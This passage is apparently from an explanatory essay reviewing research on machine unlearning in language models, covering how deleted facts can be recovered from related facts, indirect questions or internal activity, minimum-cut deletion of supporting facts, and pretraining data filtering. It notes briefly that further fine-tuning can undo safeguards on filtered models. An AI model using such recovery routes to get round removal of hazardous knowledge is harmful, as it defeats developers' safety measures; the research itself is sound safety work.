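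The five methods, two models, two ways of wording the facts and two ways of adjusting parameters make 40 settings. When the judge could use related facts as well as the target, measured effectiveness fell by at least 20% in 33 settings and by more than 30% in 27. Some of these percentages are large only because effectiveness was near zero to begin with. In the most extreme case, it fell 365%, from −0.020 to −0.093, although neither figure is evidence of unlearning.

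One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so the fact seemed forgotten when tested by itself. But the model still gave high probability to the architects being known for Brookfield Office Properties and to that company owning Brookfield Place. If the remaining probability was all on one other answer in each case, these probabilities were about 89% and 91%, down from about 98% each. The judge could still infer the target from these two facts. They don't strictly imply it, because the architects might have worked on a different building for the same company, so a test based on deduction would probably have missed the inference.

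When Wei and colleagues required the model to have more confidence in a fact before passing it to the judge, unlearning appeared more effective. An evaluator who ignores facts in which the model has low confidence will therefore overestimate how much unlearning has removed.

They also checked whether the model gave the same answers as before about neighbouring facts that didn't support the target. Here are some of their results for unlearning with questions and answers:

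| Model | Method | Parameters adjusted | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NPO | Small added set | 69.0% | 58.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen | NPO | Small added set | 5.5% | 0.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama | SCRUB | All | 95.9% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama | NegGrad+ | All | 95.6% | 90.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen | SCRUB | All | 96.3% | 94.1% | 60.7% |

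The most effective methods usually changed many answers they should have left alone. NPO did well on both measures with Llama but hardly affected Qwen, and no method was consistently good. Training on plain sentences instead of questions did less damage but also removed less. Wei and colleagues think training on questions may change how the model answers questions in general, so some of the apparent forgetting may just be a worse ability to follow instructions.

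The scores' reliability depends on the judge. The researchers read its reasoning for 50 targets and found no case where it used outside knowledge, and its scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The judge tended to score higher than the students when there were 50 to 100 related facts, where people miss connections, and lower when it overlooked an inference with several steps. But a score out of 5 isn't a probability, so we can't use it to get the likelihood ratio of what the model still believes. It also measures what an outsider could work out by questioning the model, which may never have made the inference itself.

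The experiments used small models and limited the search to three steps, so it is unclear how the results would change with a stronger model or a longer search. A longer search could find more supporting facts, but not fewer. YAGO3-10 has only 37 kinds of relation, so the search would miss any clue that doesn't fit one of them, such as a sudden increase in a finance director's travel.

### Asking about the consequences

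A model can also reveal a deleted fact by answering questions that depend on it. If it no longer identifies someone as a citizen of France but correctly answers that he was a citizen of a European country, that answer rules out every country outside Europe. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six patterns of indirect question on three models with up to 32 billion parameters.

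With one method, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 80% on direct questions but rose by about 1% on questions that required reasoning backwards from something that had failed to happen. Testing only direct questions would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone.

Unlearning sometimes lowers accuracy more on indirect questions than on direct ones. Another method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 22% on direct questions and by 88% on questions about what several things had in common. The model may have forgotten more than the direct questions showed, or unlearning may have damaged its ability to combine facts, which wouldn't count as forgetting. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

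### Cutting the supporting facts

Some newer methods try to find and delete the evidence for a fact. *GONE* (2026) proposes a method that works on a fact's neighbourhood, and tests it with chains of facts, such as one that links a film to its director and the director to a country. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that how closely a fact is connected to others in the source text helps predict whether it will survive unlearning. Well-connected facts resisted one method but were the first to be deleted by another.

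Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a method that tries to delete as few supporting facts as possible. They worked with the Harry Potter books, where a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. The method has three stages:

1. It asks the model about people connected with Ron and builds chains of facts that lead to Ginny. It also looks for names in the model's internal activity that don't appear in its answers.
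2. Another model checks whether each chain really supports the target, and the method discards the chains that don't.
3. It chooses a set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, and trains the model to forget those facts along with the target.

Computer scientists call the third stage a minimum cut. It is like closing enough roads to separate two towns while causing the least disruption. The method measures the disruption from deleting a fact by the model's confidence in it, so it tends to delete facts in which the model had low confidence.

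Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using the 100 facts with the most supporting chains for each model. They treated a chain as only as strong as its weakest link and measured how much unlearning weakened it. With NPO and additional training on facts to keep, the results were:

| Model | Facts deleted | Average weakening of supporting chains | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
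|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 56% | 95% |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 95% | 61% |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 88% | 89% |
| Gemma | Targets only | 39% | 93% |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 99.9% | 20% |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 58% | 84% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the benefit of deleting everything, with much less damage to the model. On Gemma, supporting chains kept over 40% of their strength on average after the minimum cut. Gemma's score on a reasoning test also fell from 81% to 74%, and it fell to 66% when the researchers deleted every supporting fact. With plain gradient ascent, deleting every supporting fact reduced Gemma's reasoning score to zero and changed all of its neighbouring answers.

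The cut can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found about half as many valid chains as a separate search of facts extracted from the books, and it found none for 7% of the targets. The average weakening across five unlearning methods on Qwen also fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may find a smaller share of the chains for the extra targets.

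A set of weak clues could also survive, even if they were strong evidence together, because the second stage discards any chain that doesn't support the target by itself. Breaking each chain at its weakest link leaves the other links in place as possible clues.

### Bounds on what remains

For Wei and colleagues, unlearning succeeds if the judge's score is no higher than a chosen value. For Wang and colleagues, it succeeds if the model's confidence is no higher than a chosen value, either in the target or in the weakest link of each chain. Both thresholds are ceilings, like the ones the managers considered for the assistant's credence, rather than limits on how far the odds move.

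*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) states a bound on the edited training data instead. Let p₁ be the distribution of the data to forget, p₂ that of the data to keep, and p that of the edited data. The definition requires

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average weight of evidence that a sample from the first provides for the first over the second. The edited data must therefore differ greatly from what the developer wants to forget and closely resemble what the developer wants to keep.

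However, edited documents can differ greatly from the originals and still be informative. Suppose 90% of the original documents about a company give the right answer about a sale, and the editor reverses the answers so that only 10% do. The divergence between the edited and original documents is about 1.8, which is large. But anyone who knows what the editor did can reverse the answers again, so each document still has a likelihood ratio of 9.

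*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Wei and colleagues' work, derives bounds on how much information about a forbidden answer remains after unlearning. The amount in a model's output can be very small if developers alter only the last stage of processing, which turns internal activity into words. The amount in the earlier activity stays above a minimum that doesn't depend on the last stage. This explains how a model can pass every test of its answers and still reveal the fact to someone who examines its internal activity. But both bounds are averages, so they allow rare outputs that reveal the answer.

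### Leaving a subject out from the start

Developers can filter a subject out of the training data instead of deleting it from a trained model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for a branch of biology that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data for some of the models. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to restore documents that were probably harmless.

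On the standard multiple-choice test of this subject, always choosing the longest of the four answers is right 46% of the time, so a model can beat chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the options together and instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

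The filtered models' ignorance also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, whereas a few hundred steps usually reverse safeguards that developers add after training. If the other 91% of the documents had implied most of the missing knowledge, the models would probably have shown some of it.

Filtering out a whole subject removes much of the supporting evidence along with the facts. This is more like cutting two million letters of DNA around Watson's APOE gene than blanking out the gene alone. But the filter works by recognising words, so it keeps any document that implies something about the subject without using two of the listed terms.

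Filtering also doesn't limit what a model can learn later. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. A non-expert would find the questions difficult without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the summary was in their prompt. Because the summary contained the answer, this mainly shows that the models could still read, not how well they would combine several partial clues. Another method disrupts a model's internal activity when the subject comes up, and it stopped the models from using the summaries. However, no combination of safeguards withstood further training together with a summary in the prompt.

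O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on deliberately false documents about the subject, which often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents gave the models enough exposure to the subject to exploit patterns in the test questions.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual medical tokens out of the training data and left the rest of each document. This suppressed medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of sizes, even though larger models might be expected to be better at reconstructing a missing subject from what remains. With filtering, the largest model needed 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same level of medical ability.

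Medicine may be an easier case than a single fact such as a company's sale, because it contains many details that little else implies.
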